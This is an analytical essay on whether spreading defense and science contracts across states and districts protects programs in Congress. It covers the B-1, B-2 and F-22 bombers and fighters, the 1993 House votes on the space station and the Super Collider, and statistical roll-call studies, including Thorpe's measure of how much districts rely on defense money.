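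Carter left some money for research, and the four prototypes kept flying until 1981. When Reagan ordered 100 B-1s that October, Rockwell still had a tested design and engineers who knew it. The research money probably helped the revival more than the smaller suppliers did, because an abandoned design would have taken longer to restart and been harder to defend against newer ideas. But four years of lobbying under Carter had not restored production, and Reagan restored it in his first year.

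Two fatal crashes did not change the order for 100 B-1s. In August 1984 a prototype crashed in California, killing Rockwell's chief test pilot. The company rolled out the first production aircraft less than a week later. Investigators blamed the crew's handling of the fuel balance, so the crash gave the bomber's opponents little evidence against it. In September 1987 a B-1 hit a large bird over Colorado and crashed, killing three of the six people aboard. Rockwell was due to deliver the last aircraft the following April, so almost none of the order was left to cancel.

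### The B-2's 383 districts

Northrop designed the B-2 to be very hard to detect by radar. For most of the 1980s the program was secret, and only a few members of Congress knew what it cost. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (Young, 2022), an Air Force officer's dissertation, describes how secrecy freed the program from having to win over anyone else. Secrecy did little to keep the price down. In 1987 Northrop asked for about $2.1 billion for the first five production aircraft. The Air Force made a lower offer, hoping to settle at $1.5 or $1.6 billion. Northrop then raised its price to about $2.3 billion, and the Air Force accepted.

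The companies in the network sometimes had conflicting interests. Boeing, a major subcontractor, lobbied Congress to open the production contract to competition. According to a B-2 official whom Young interviewed, Northrop threatened to throw Boeing off the program. The proposal was dropped after a study by the research organization RAND found that switching builders would add billions to the cost.

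In 1989, with the B-2 now public and under attack, Northrop released formerly classified data showing that it had suppliers in 46 states and 383 of the 435 House districts. The count included districts with even a small amount of B-2 work. James Fallows gives these figures in a passage that Opalo quotes, and writes that the members trying to cut the bomber "got nowhere" once the breadth of the work became clear.

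That year's votes only partly support Fallows. Ron Dellums and John Kasich proposed stopping the B-2 at the 11 aircraft Congress had already funded. Ike Skelton, whose Missouri district would host the bombers, wanted full funding if the aircraft met performance guarantees. The House instead chose a compromise that continued production on a slower schedule, and Congress paid for five more aircraft.

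The Berlin Wall fell that November. In April 1990 Cheney cut the planned fleet from 132 to 75, and later that year the House refused to buy any more. Northrop's list showed B-2 work in all but 52 districts, so a House majority of 218 had to include at least 166 members whose districts had some. The Senate still wanted more bombers, but the final law included none. The next year's law paid for one. In January 1992 President Bush announced that production would stop at 20, and Congress added one test aircraft to that total.

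| Date of plan | Aircraft | Approximate cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | 132 | $516 million |
| April 1990 | 75 | $815 million |
| January 1992 | 20 | $2 billion |

Although the dollars are not all from the same year, the totals show that the contractors lost most of their orders but a much smaller share of their expected income. That is because design and tooling cost the same however many bombers the Air Force bought. Cheney expected to save $9 billion by dropping 57 aircraft. The remaining 75 would cost $61 billion at $815 million each, so a 43 percent cut in aircraft saved only about 13 percent of the money. Twenty aircraft at $2 billion each come to $40 billion, nearly 60 percent of the 1988 estimate for less than a sixth of the planned fleet.

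The final cut began when General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, recommended stopping at 20 B-2s because the service could not afford them at that price while its budget was shrinking. Cheney was disappointed but did not resist. Once the Air Force stopped seeking more B-2s, members of Congress who wanted them could no longer argue that they were only giving the military what it asked for.

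The supplier list may have helped keep B-2 production going between 1989 and 1992, but the money already spent explains it equally well. Cheney canceled the Navy's A-12 bomber in January 1991, after $5 billion had been spent on it. By then the government had spent $31.5 billion on the B-2, which Young thinks made complete cancellation less likely. He attributes the small fleet to the Soviet collapse, the price, fraud allegations against Northrop and the failure to build support in Congress early on.

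The Air Force faced the same problem with the B-2's successor, the B-21. It kept the subcontractors' names secret until industry and retired generals pressed for their release. One former commander told a conference, "We have to start building the advocacy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### How contractors count jobs

Lockheed Martin, the F-22's prime contractor, said the fighter supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states. Malenic, a reporter for Defense Daily, explained that about 25,000 of these were at Lockheed Martin, Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and their direct suppliers. The other 70,000 were "indirect", meaning they were at companies further down the supply chain. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported the company's figures for California as 6,500 direct and 13,000 indirect jobs at 262 locations, more than in Georgia, where Lockheed Martin assembled the aircraft.

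The F-35 estimates show how contractors arrive at such totals. AeroDynamic Advisory's *Evaluating the Economic Impact of the F-35* sorts suppliers into four tiers. The first tier sells to Lockheed Martin, the second sells to the first, and so on. After profit, a typical first-tier company spends 50 to 70 percent of its income on suppliers, a second-tier company 30 to 50 percent and a third-tier company 20 to 30 percent. If we take the middle of each range and ignore profit, an order of $100 leads to further orders of $60, $24 and $6. The four orders add up to $190 of sales, although the government has bought only $100 of parts.

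The consultancy then applies a multiplier for employees' spending on housing, food and other local purchases. It counts this spending as indirect and lower-tier suppliers as direct, whereas Lockheed Martin's F-22 figures count those suppliers as indirect. The two programs' "indirect" totals therefore cover different groups of people. The consultancy's wider count of maintenance also includes work by military crews, whose wages do not depend on a supplier's contract.

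Lockheed Martin claimed 2.8 indirect jobs for each direct one on the F-22, and its 2014 job count for the F-35 works out to the same ratio. Hartung, who had criticized that ratio, thought the F-35 total was about twice the true number, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report Raises Doubts about F-35 Jobs Claims*. If the direct count was right, halving the total leaves about one indirect job for each direct one.

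A more basic problem is that these workers might not lose their jobs if production stopped. The American Prospect quoted the journalist David Axe, who objected that the 95,000 included people at firms for which the F-22 was only one source of business among many, and assembly workers who were in demand on other aircraft programs.

The claim also looks too large for the money involved. In 2009 supporters wanted $1.75 billion for seven more F-22s, and Senator Christopher Dodd of Connecticut told colleagues that 95,000 jobs depended on it. That is about $18,000 a job, too little to pay a skilled worker for a year. Counting only the 25,000 direct jobs gives $70,000 each, which is more plausible but leaves little for materials. However, earlier orders were still funding many of these jobs, and seven more aircraft would have kept the production line open for later orders.

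### The Senate votes to end the F-22

The Air Force designed the F-22 in the 1980s to defeat large numbers of Soviet fighters. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed ending production at 187 aircraft. The House still passed a defense bill with money for more, and the Senate Armed Services Committee narrowly voted to add $1.75 billion for them. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, asked the full Senate to remove the money. The Senate agreed on 21 July by 58 votes to 40, according to the Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00235*. The final law also left the money out.

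If 44 states had suppliers, only 12 senators came from states without any, so at least 46 of the 58 who voted to end production had some F-22 work in their own states. Many of those states probably had only a few suppliers, and the senators who fought hardest for the aircraft came from states that stood to lose much more work. Both Georgia senators voted to continue production. Dodd said 2,000 to 4,000 people in Connecticut would lose their jobs, and Patty Murray of Washington, where Boeing was a large employer, defended the country's manufacturing base.

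President Obama had promised to veto the bill if it included more F-22s. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia complained that he had never seen the White House lobby so hard, according to WBUR (2009). Because of the veto threat, members who supported the seven additional fighters risked delaying the whole defense bill.

The amendment also had beneficiaries, because Levin and McCain proposed to restore money for operations and military personnel that the committee had cut to provide part of the $1.75 billion. The armed services could see which of their accounts had been cut to fund the F-22, whereas taxpayers may hardly notice the cost of a weapon.

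Air Force leaders opposed buying more F-22s, though the service was divided. In a letter included in the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2009), General John Corley, who ran Air Combat Command, wrote that the country needed 381 F-22s and that 187 would put its strategy at high risk. In the same debate, Chambliss said that the Air Force chief of staff had put the military requirement at 243 but could not afford them. Chambliss also pointed out that every official Levin had cited against the aircraft was a presidential appointee, so the service's official position may not have been independent of the president's. But Gates had said that more F-22s would come at the expense of other programs, which gave Air Force leaders their own reason to stop buying them.

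An F-22 crashed in California on 25 March 2009, killing a Lockheed Martin test pilot, less than two weeks before Gates announced his decision, but the crash played no visible part in the debate. Levin and McCain made arguments that did not depend on it. They said that the military had enough F-22s, that the planes cost too much and that the F-35 could do more of the work. McCain added that the F-22 had never flown over Iraq or Afghanistan.

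### The F-35 as substitute work

The government was ending the F-22 just as it increased purchases of the F-35, another Lockheed Martin fighter. Senator Ted Kaufman of Delaware argued that F-35 production would probably make up for the lost jobs. The Pentagon expected to buy more than 2,400 F-35s in total. Pratt & Whitney made the engines for both aircraft, but Boeing, a main partner on the F-22, had lost the 2001 competition to build the F-35.

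Dodd accepted that new work was coming but thought it would come too late. His figures for Pratt & Whitney's engines seemed to contradict Levin's figures for planned aircraft purchases, and the two argued about them on the Senate floor.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 engines to be built | 48 | 11 | 0 |
| F-35 engines to be built | 19 | 32 | 41 |
| Total engines | 67 | 43 | 41 |
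| F-35s in the Pentagon's budget plan | 30 | 70 | 109 |

Both could be right, because Dodd was counting engines by the year workers would build them and Levin was counting aircraft by the budget year in which Congress would pay for them. Dodd said payment came 20 to 24 months before production. The F-22 has two engines and the F-35 has one, so switching to the F-35 also hurt an engine maker more than an aircraft assembler. Lockheed Martin could expect growing orders after a transition, while some machinists in Connecticut faced a gap of two or three years.

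Substitute work therefore made it easier for senators to vote to end the F-22, although it did not protect everyone. They could point to other work for the largest contractor and some of its suppliers, and they could still support another fighter program. Ten senators would have had to change sides to save the F-22, and nobody knows how many would have done so if Lockheed Martin had had no other fighter to build.

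Hartung (2014), in *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn’t Working Anymore*, argued that too few places had enough F-35 jobs for those jobs to decide votes on its funding. The program has continued, and Lockheed Martin now reports 1,650 suppliers. The program's survival does not prove Hartung wrong, because the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all wanted the aircraft, and by 2009 the Pentagon's plans for its fighter force depended on it.

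### Which conditions differed

| Decision | President | Air Force leadership | Other work for the main contractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-1, 1977 | Against | For | Shuttle orbiters and B-1 research | Production canceled |
| B-1, 1981 | For | For | Shuttle orbiters | 100 built |
| B-2, 1990–91 | For 75 aircraft | For | Nothing comparable | One more aircraft funded |
| B-2, 1992 | For stopping at 20 | For stopping at 20 | Nothing comparable | 21 built |
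| F-22, 2009 | Against | Against | F-35 | Ended at 187 |

Each of the three aircraft had suppliers in 44 to 48 states, so lobbyists could tell almost every senator about jobs at home. The breadth of the networks therefore can't explain why Congress funded all 100 of the B-1s that Reagan ordered but only a fraction of the B-2s and F-22s that the Air Force had once planned.

In 1981, when the Cold War made Congress willing to spend, support from the president and the Air Force was enough to revive the B-1. The B-2 also had the support of both in 1990, but Congress doubted that the threat still justified the price. Air Force support alone did not save the B-1 in 1977, although the Marines' support helped save the Osprey in 1989. Production of the B-2 and F-22 ended when Air Force leaders stopped asking for more aircraft.

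The effect of substitute work is harder to judge. Lockheed Martin had the F-35, but Northrop had nothing of similar size to replace the B-2 and had lost the contest to build the F-22 in 1991. Congress ended both programs, so a contractor does not need a replacement contract for its program to end. Such a contract may still reduce resistance, especially from a prime contractor that needs the Pentagon's goodwill for its next aircraft.

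Party control may also help explain why Carter and Obama succeeded and Cheney failed. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress in 1977 and 2009, so members who defended the B-1 or F-22 often had to oppose a president of their own party. Democrats also controlled Congress when Cheney, a Republican defense secretary, tried to cancel the Osprey. Party loyalty has limits, though, since a Republican Congress rejected Trump's plan to end SLS.

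## The space station and the Super Collider in 1993

The fate of the B-1, B-2 and F-22 depended partly on what the Air Force wanted. In 1993 the House voted on two civilian projects that no armed service was asking for. One was the space station NASA had been developing since 1984, a forerunner of the International Space Station. The other was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator the Department of Energy was building in a 53-mile oval tunnel around Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists wanted it mainly to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass.

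On 23 June 1993 the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station. The next day almost the same members voted 280 to 150 to end the collider, and Congress canceled it in October. Both projects had grown more expensive, and both had suppliers in most states and large interests in Texas. Neither had suffered a fatal accident, so the two votes test only how well contracts protect a program from budget cuts.

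### Costs, contracts and jobs

| | Space station | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | $8 billion (1984) | $4.4 billion (1988) |
| Estimate in 1993 | $25.5 billion, for a smaller design | About $11 billion |
| Spent by 1993 | $9 billion | About $2 billion |
| Planned for fiscal 1994 | $2.1 billion | $640 million |
| Reach of the contracts | 2,000 businesses in 40 states (1991) | About 20,000 contracts in most states |
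| Main locations | California, Texas, Alabama, Pennsylvania | Texas, with a magnet factory in Louisiana |

In late 1987 NASA chose McDonnell Douglas, Rockwell's Rocketdyne division, Boeing and General Electric as the station's main contractors. The official in charge said their contracts would provide 12,000 jobs "spread all over the United States". But the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Names Space Station Contractors* reported that most of the jobs would go to California, Texas, Alabama and Pennsylvania, which together had about a quarter of House seats.

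In 1991, a House subcommittee cut almost all the space station's money and gave it to veterans' hospitals, housing and other programs. NASA responded by telling Congress that the station benefited 2,000 businesses in 40 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions in O.C. Pacts Ride on Space Lab Fight*. A year later David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, called the station "a flying pork machine" and said NASA had placed contracts in a majority of congressional districts (Los Angeles Times, 1992). If he was right, many of the 215 members who voted to cancel the station in 1993 had station work in their own districts.

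Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC*, a history of the project, that the collider's supporters also counted contracts with businesses in most states, some 20,000 in all. But 5,000 to 8,000 of the jobs were to be at the site, and the largest factory elsewhere was to be a General Dynamics plant in Hammond, Louisiana, that would make the superconducting magnets.

The American Institute of Physics (AIP), whose newsletter followed both projects, asked why Congress had funded the station and ended the collider. In *Looking Back* (1993), AIP said that the station supported far more jobs and spread them more widely. The published job counts don't clearly support this. In *It's Over* (1993), AIP expected the end of the collider to affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide, more than the 12,000 NASA had promised, although NASA's figure covered only four contracts that hadn't yet begun. The yearly budgets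 are a better guide, and the station's was more than three times as large as the collider's.

A House that cared only about the federal deficit, the supposed issue in both votes, would have canceled the station before the collider, because finishing the station would cost another $16.5 billion and finishing the collider roughly $9 billion. Canceling either project would have saved little at first. The amendment to end the station left $1.2 billion of the year's $2.1 billion to close the program, and Congress eventually spent the collider's entire $640 million on shutting it down.

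### Who voted for each project

Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas voted almost unanimously for the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). California had more than 4,000 station workers, and its members voted 33 to 18 to keep the project. The newspaper listed each California member's vote, so readers can compare them with members of the same party from other states.

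| Votes to keep the station, 23 June | California | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 15 of 30 (50%) | 89 of 227 (39%) |
| Republicans | 18 of 21 (86%) | 94 of 152 (62%) |

Californians in both parties supported the station more than their colleagues from other states did, as the contractor explanation predicts. The comparison is rough, because "other states" includes Texas, Florida and Alabama, and because Californians may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Still, the station survived by one vote, so even a small effect of local jobs would have been enough to save it. But Anthony Beilenson, a Los Angeles Democrat, voted to end the project even though he said many station workers lived in his district.

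The states with the most work could not have saved the station by themselves. Even if every member from Texas, Alabama, Florida and Pennsylvania had voted with the 33 Californians, they would have had only 114 votes, so at least 102 had to come from other states.

The collider had fewer supporters outside its home state. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists the 143 members who still supported it in October. They included 27 of the 29 Texans who voted, six of Louisiana's seven members, and all seven Alabamians. One of the Alabamians, Tom Bevill, chaired the subcommittee that funded the collider. Alabama also needed Texan votes for the station, so members may have traded votes, though no one seems to have documented it. Tim Roemer of Indiana, who led the opposition to the station, voted for the collider.

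Support from party leaders made little difference to the collider. Brill's dissertation on House votes in 1993 and 1994, *Public Policy and Legislative Choice*, found that members' local interests counted for more than ideology on bills handing out local benefits. It also found that members tended to follow party leaders when those leaders were united. The majority leader, the minority leader and both parties' whips voted for the collider in October, but it lost by 139 votes.

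### Possible reasons for the difference

President Clinton officially supported both projects but worked much harder for the station. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, made more than 100 calls to wavering members in the 36 hours before the first vote, and Vice President Gore went to the Capitol on the day of the vote to meet about two dozen of them. Five days later the House voted again, this time on the station's funding, and kept it by 220 to 196. Before that vote, Gore summoned more than two dozen freshman Democrats who had opposed the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs Smaller Space Station* (1993). Some of the improvement over the first vote came from absences, since the House was meeting on a Monday.

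Accounts of how hard the president pushed for the collider range from a "medium" effort to almost none. His first budget extended construction by three years, which lowered the yearly cost but raised the total.

The White House may well have saved the station on 23 June, since any lobbying campaign could change one vote. The same effort is less likely to have saved the collider, which needed 65 members to change sides. The station got 66 more votes than the collider, 47 from Republicans and 19 from Democrats, and a Democratic White House had less influence over Republicans. The change of president also had only a small net effect on support for the station. *NASA Funding in Congress* (Machay and Steinberg, 2020) cites earlier research showing that a dozen Republicans who had backed the station under President Bush opposed it under Clinton, while 13 Democrats went from opposing it to backing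 it.

Republicans had several reasons to prefer the station. Some of its jobs were in aerospace regions of the West and Southwest that mattered to the party in elections, which was one reason the Bush White House had lobbied for it in 1991. The station also represented human spaceflight, and NASA told Congress that canceling it would end future American exploration by astronauts. Assembling the 1991 design required at least 23 shuttle flights, so the shuttle's contractors had a stake in the station too. No existing program as large as the shuttle depended on the collider.

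NASA's existing centers helped in a similar way. Centers in Texas, Alabama, Ohio and Maryland managed the station contracts, so those states had government employees as well as contractors to protect. Members from Ohio and Maryland chaired the House and Senate subcommittees that wrote NASA's budget. But the collider had friendly chairmen too, so they can't explain the different results. Their support may even have hurt the collider. In 1992 the House voted to end it, but House negotiators who favored it accepted the Senate's decision to fund it. In 1993 Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who led the opposition, asked members not to let a few negotiators overrule them again.

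Foreign partners explain the June votes less well than they first appear to. The government had expected other countries to contribute $1.7 billion to the collider, but by 1992 only India had promised anything, $50 million in equipment and work. Canada, Japan and several European countries had agreed in 1988 to build parts of the station, and abandoning it would have broken an international agreement. But the station came within a vote of cancellation even with those partners, and Russia joined only after the June votes. In 1994 the House kept the station by 278 to 155. AIP (1994) attributed that result partly to the Russian agreement and partly to the redesign, lower costs and White House lobbying.

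Many people at the time blamed the collider's defeat on the new House members elected in 1992, who had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 new members who voted on the collider, 81 opposed it. The rest of the House also opposed it by nearly two to one, so it would have lost without the new members' votes.

The physicists the collider was meant to serve also disagreed about it. Philip Anderson, a Nobel Prize winner who studied solid materials, told Congress that his field produced more practical benefits for less money. Many scientists also doubted the space station's value for research, but its supporters did not rely on scientists' backing. The Marine Corps had given members of Congress from any state a reason to vote for the Osprey, but physicists were too divided to do the same for the collider.

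The Senate voted to keep both projects by similar margins, 59 to 40 for the station and 57 to 42 for the collider, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) and *Back from the Precipice* (1993). One possible reason is that thinly spread contracts reach a larger share of senators than of House members, because a state is much more likely than a district to contain a supplier. Another is that two thirds of senators had not faced voters in 1992, when the deficit was a major issue.

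### The contest for the collider's site

The government invited every state to compete for the collider in April 1987, and more than half took steps to enter. At a conference during the contest, the governors of Colorado, Ohio, South Dakota and North Carolina promised to back the collider even if another state won it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bizarre Marriage of Science, Politics*. But in an essay quoted by Jacobs (2012), the physicist Steven Weinberg recalled a senator telling him that the collider had a hundred supporters in the Senate and would have only two once the government chose a site.

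Support should fall once a site is chosen, because most of the competing states no longer stand to gain. The government expected the finished machine to bring $270 million a year into the local economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Selected for $4.4-Billion Supercollider* (1988). Suppose that 25 states had equal chances of winning, and that all 50 equally shared a federal bill of $270 million a year. Before the choice, each competitor's chance was worth $10.8 million a year and its taxes cost $5.4 million, so all 25 gained by supporting the project. Afterwards, the winner was $264.6 million a year ahead, and the other 49 states were each $5.4 million behind.

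The Energy Department chose Texas for the Super Collider in November 1988, two days after Bush, who called the state home, won the presidency. Texas had promised $1 billion toward the project, and the department rated the Texas site the best. Senators from Illinois, Michigan and Arizona, three of the losing finalists, immediately complained about politics or asked for a review.

Support lasted longer than the senator had predicted. In June 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*). In 1991 an attempt to cancel the collider failed by 251 to 165, according to the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*. Opponents in the Senate warned that year that the collider would mean closing existing laboratories in Illinois, New York or California, yet five of those states' six senators voted for it. The House turned against the project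 only in 1992, after its estimated cost had passed $8 billion and a budget law had limited total spending. In 1993, 57 senators still supported it.

The losing states had nevertheless become much less reliable supporters. In October 1993, only eight of about 66 voting House members (12 percent) from the six losing finalist states supported the collider, compared with 32 percent from the remaining states, excluding Texas and Louisiana. None of Colorado's six members voted for it, although the state's governor had promised his support. Without a similar breakdown of the 1989 vote, it isn't certain that losing the contest caused this. But the low support is consistent with these states having had little reason to oppose the collider while money was available and no local reason to defend it once money was short.

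Riordan argues that the department had to hold the contest because Congress would not have let it give such an expensive project to an existing laboratory without one. He and his coauthors later estimated that building the collider beside Fermilab, the government's accelerator laboratory in Illinois, would have saved about $2 billion. Building there would also have given the project an established workforce and a large congressional delegation to defend it. Only two of Illinois's 20 House members voted for the collider in October. That month Congress also ended work on the Yellow Creek rocket plant, another project with most of its jobs in one place.

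Large contracts could still win support in a state without the site. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana at first opposed the collider. After General Dynamics committed to the magnet factory in his state, he became the collider's most important defender in the Senate, where he chaired the subcommittee that funded it. His switch is good evidence that the factory mattered, though he also developed a real interest in the physics.

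Smaller contracts had no visible effect of this kind. The Portland Press Herald (1993) reported that Silvex, a metal-plating firm in Maine with 80 workers, was close to winning $65 million of collider work over four years when Congress ended the project. Neither of Maine's House members voted to save the collider, and George Mitchell, the Maine senator who led the Senate's Democrats, opposed both the collider and the space station.

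## What studies of congressional votes find

In the votes on the space station and the Super Collider, local contracts seemed to matter in California but not in Maine. Roll-call studies compare the recorded votes of hundreds of members with their party, ideology and local contract money. Most find that contract money changes few votes once party and ideology are accounted for. One large study finds a stronger effect in districts that depend on the defense industry.

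### How the studies work

A simple roll-call study gives every member a score, such as the share of votes they cast in favor of defense spending, and fits an equation to the scores:

score = a + b × local stake + c × party + d × ideology + error.

The number b measures how much the score rises with the local stake among members of the same party and ideology. Without the other terms, b would also include the effect of members' convictions. For example, a conservative whose district contains a bomber factory might have voted for the bomber even without the factory.

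Researchers can measure the local stake by contract dollars, jobs or the number of factories, and each measure can give a different estimate of how much that stake affects votes. They also have to choose which votes to study. A vote on one aircraft tests whether members protect their own contracts, while an average over many defense votes tests whether local contracts make members more hawkish in general.

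### Studies that find little effect

Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, asked how directly a vote has to affect a district before it influences the district's representative. One of his examples was Robert Leggett, a California Democrat who was among the Armed Services Committee's strongest supporters of lower military spending. Leggett still lobbied for the naval shipyard and air base in his area, and said he would not end a submarine contract that employed 8,000 people in his district. Ray thought almost any member would protect such a contract, but he wanted to know whether those jobs would also lead a member to support the Pentagon's policies in general.

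Earlier research gave little reason to think so. Ray reported that senators from states with unusually large military business were more likely to be hawks, but the correlations were small, and party and ideology may have mattered more. Tests in the House also found little evidence of a link. Two Democratic doves from states with a lot of military business, Ernest Gruening of Alaska and Ralph Yarborough of Texas, may have lost votes because of their views, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

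Averages can hide cases like Leggett's. He defended the contracts in his own district, but a study of general hawkishness would count him as uninfluenced by local contracts.

Studies of particular weapons avoid that problem, and they also found that ideology mattered more. Richard Fleisher's *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (1985) found this by comparing senators' ideology with their states' gains from the aircraft. James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about strategic weapons in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990). Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) found little evidence that spreading subcontracts wins votes for a weapon.

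*Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics* (Fleck and Kilby, 2001) looks outside the military, at contracts from the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) and House votes on aid in 1995–96. USAID had a strong motive to court members because the end of the Cold War and a new Republican majority had weakened support for aid. In Fleck and Kilby's model, the agency could win a larger budget by placing contracts in politically useful districts, but this would make aid less effective. They found little evidence that USAID did so, apparently because contracts did not affect members' votes on aid. The result may not apply to weapons, since probably few towns depend on an aid contractor the way some depend on an aircraft plant.

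Party remained a strong predictor in more recent votes. *Explanations of Military Spending* (Seiglie and Xiang, 2022) examined defense votes in the House in 2011–12, using an item response model to estimate members' positions from all their votes. Republicans were substantially more likely to favor military spending in every version of the analysis.

According to a War Prevention Initiative summary of their results, support was higher in districts with more veterans and lower unemployment. The unemployment result can't rule out the need for jobs as the main motive. That motive should produce the most support where unemployment is high, but defense jobs themselves reduce unemployment.

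*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* argues that most of this research defines economic interests too narrowly, counting what constituents earn from supplying the military but not their stake in the broader goals of security policy. An exporter with no defense contracts, for instance, might want the Navy to protect shipping. Counting such interests would make economics look more important, but not contracts themselves, so the objection doesn't help the case for political engineering.

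Timing may also explain some of the weak results. In the civilian programs that Cohen and Noll studied, pressure to protect jobs peaked once work was under way. Suppose a local contract raises a member's support for a program by 2 percentage points during research and by 12 points during production. A study with equal numbers of votes from each stage would report an average effect of 7 points, which understates the effect during production, when programs become hard to stop.

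### Thorpe's measure of economic reliance

Thorpe (2014), in *The American Warfare State*, argues that members of Congress respond to how much their districts rely economically on defense money, as well as to the presence of defense facilities. A district with few other industries depends more on a weapons plant than a district with a diverse economy and an identical plant. She argues that earlier researchers missed this because they generally treated defense money as equally important wherever it went.

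The same distinction applies to states. At a Brookings event (2019), a speaker ranked states by defense spending as a share of their economies. Virginia came first by a wide margin, and Hawaii, Alaska, Maine and Connecticut also stood out. Some of these states have small economies, so even modest defense spending can matter a great deal there.

Thorpe also had better data on companies than earlier researchers. Much information about employment under defense contracts is classified, so they had often relied on the locations of military bases. Thorpe compiled the locations of the leading defense companies' facilities in every congressional district. She also used the government's contract database and mapping software to trace contracts to subcontractors, which she says eventually receive most of the money.

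To measure reliance, she combined the number of defense facilities in a district with its population density, on the assumption that thinly populated places tend to have less diverse economies. Thorpe's *Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics* covers all 435 districts in three Congresses, from 1993 to 1998. The figures imply that she subtracted each district's density from the highest density in her data, 196,603 people per square mile, and multiplied the result by the number of facilities:

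reliance = (196,603 − density) × facilities.

By itself, this number is close to a simple count of facilities, because the weight varies much less between districts than the count does. A district with 100 people per square mile gets a weight of 196,503, and one with 20,000 gets 176,603, which is 10 percent less. The number of facilities ranges from 0 to 16.

The study can still separate reliance from presence, because density and facilities also appear as variables of their own. Let F be the number of facilities, L the low-density weight and Z all the other variables. The usual equation is then

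score = a + b₁F + b₂L + b₃(L × F) + Z + error.

One more facility changes the score by b₁ + b₃L. If b₃ is positive, a facility has more effect in a thinly populated district than in a crowded one. An equation without the b₃ term would give one average effect for both kinds of district, which could be close to zero even if the effect in rural districts was large.

Thorpe also accounted for party, ideology, the number of military personnel in the district, defense committee membership and campaign contributions from the defense industry. She told UW Today, the University of Washington's news site, that the most consistent supporters of military spending and war disproportionately come from districts that rely unusually heavily on that spending. In her view, this shows that an important subset of members has strong interests that earlier statistical work missed.

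### The difference between the parties

Thorpe's *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes* lists 34 votes on controversial weapons, general defense cuts and arms sales. She gave members a 1 for each vote in favor of military spending or arms sales and a 0 for each vote against.

| House districts, 1993–98 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Average support score | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.30 | 0.22 |
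| Average number of defense facilities | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| Average people per square mile | 13,574 | 3,117 |
| Average defense-industry contributions | $10,372 | $13,219 |

The 0.47 gap between the parties limits how much local reliance can explain. The average Republican supported the defense position in nearly nine in ten votes, so even perfect support would have raised the Republican average by only 0.12. Democratic support could have risen much more. Density also varied almost five times as much among Democratic districts as among Republican ones, so the effect of reliance is easier to estimate for Democrats.

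Local factories also can't explain most of the Republicans' support. In Thorpe's *Appendix 6.1. Descriptive statistics*, which covers a later period, half of the Republican districts had no more than one defense facility. Republican districts averaged 2.5 facilities and Democratic districts 2.4. The districts differed more in population density, with a median of about 1,800 people per square mile for Republicans and about 14,600 for Democrats.

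A high score also doesn't prove that a member was protecting a local contract. The set included one vote on nuclear waste research and another on military assistance for countries joining NATO. A third vote restored 38 military construction projects that President Clinton had vetoed, and passed 352 to 6. The average over 34 such votes is closer to Ray's measure of hawkishness than to a test of whether members defend their own suppliers.

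### Which districts counted as reliant

Thorpe's *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts* lists 83 House districts from 2005–06, about a fifth of the total. Republicans held about two thirds of them. The order of the list matches population density divided by the number of facilities, so a district ranks high if it has many facilities or few people per square mile.

| District | People per square mile | Facilities | Density per facility | Rank |
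|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska (whole state) | 2 | 13 | 0.2 | 1 |
| South Dakota (whole state) | 33 | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Alabama's 5th | 531 | 17 | 31 | 14 |
| Washington's 1st | 4,312 | 12 | 359 | 73 |
| Virginia's 8th | 19,173 | 47 | 408 | 77 |
| Texas's 12th | 1,931 | 3 | 644 | 80 |

The top of the list fits the argument fairly well. Alaska has few large industries, and Alabama's 5th district includes Huntsville, where the Army and NASA have major centers.

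Other entries fit less well. South Dakota ranks sixth with only two facilities because so few people live there, although the state also has farming and banking. Washington's 1st district, in the Seattle suburbs, and Virginia's 8th, just outside Washington, D.C., both had many other employers. Texas's 12th district included much of Fort Worth, where Lockheed Martin assembles fighters, yet it is near the bottom because the method counts each facility as one, whether it is a small office or a plant with thousands of employees.

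Defense wages as a share of all local wages would measure reliance more directly, but Thorpe reasonably used a substitute because much of the employment data is secret. Errors in the substitute could make her estimates understate the effect of real dependence. They could also make defense jobs appear to explain votes that come from other features of rural districts, such as more conservative voters. Her statistical controls reduce this second problem but do not remove it.

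Local reliance may make Congress unlikely to start a cancellation, but it doesn't ensure that Congress will prevent one. The executive branch ended production of the B-2 and F-22, and Congress eventually went along both times. Thorpe writes that Congress did not eliminate a single weapon production line after the fall of the Soviet Union, even when officials testified that many of the weapons were no longer necessary, but the measurements above can't support a conclusion that broad.

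### Where subcontract money goes

Roll-call studies often match members of Congress with the contracts recorded in their districts, which can be misleading when the prime contractor subcontracts the work. Park, Zhou and Zubairy, economists studying defense procurement, found that more than 70 percent of subcontract dollars cross a state line and about 90 percent cross a county line. A contract recorded in Fort Worth may therefore pay workers in Ohio or Connecticut.

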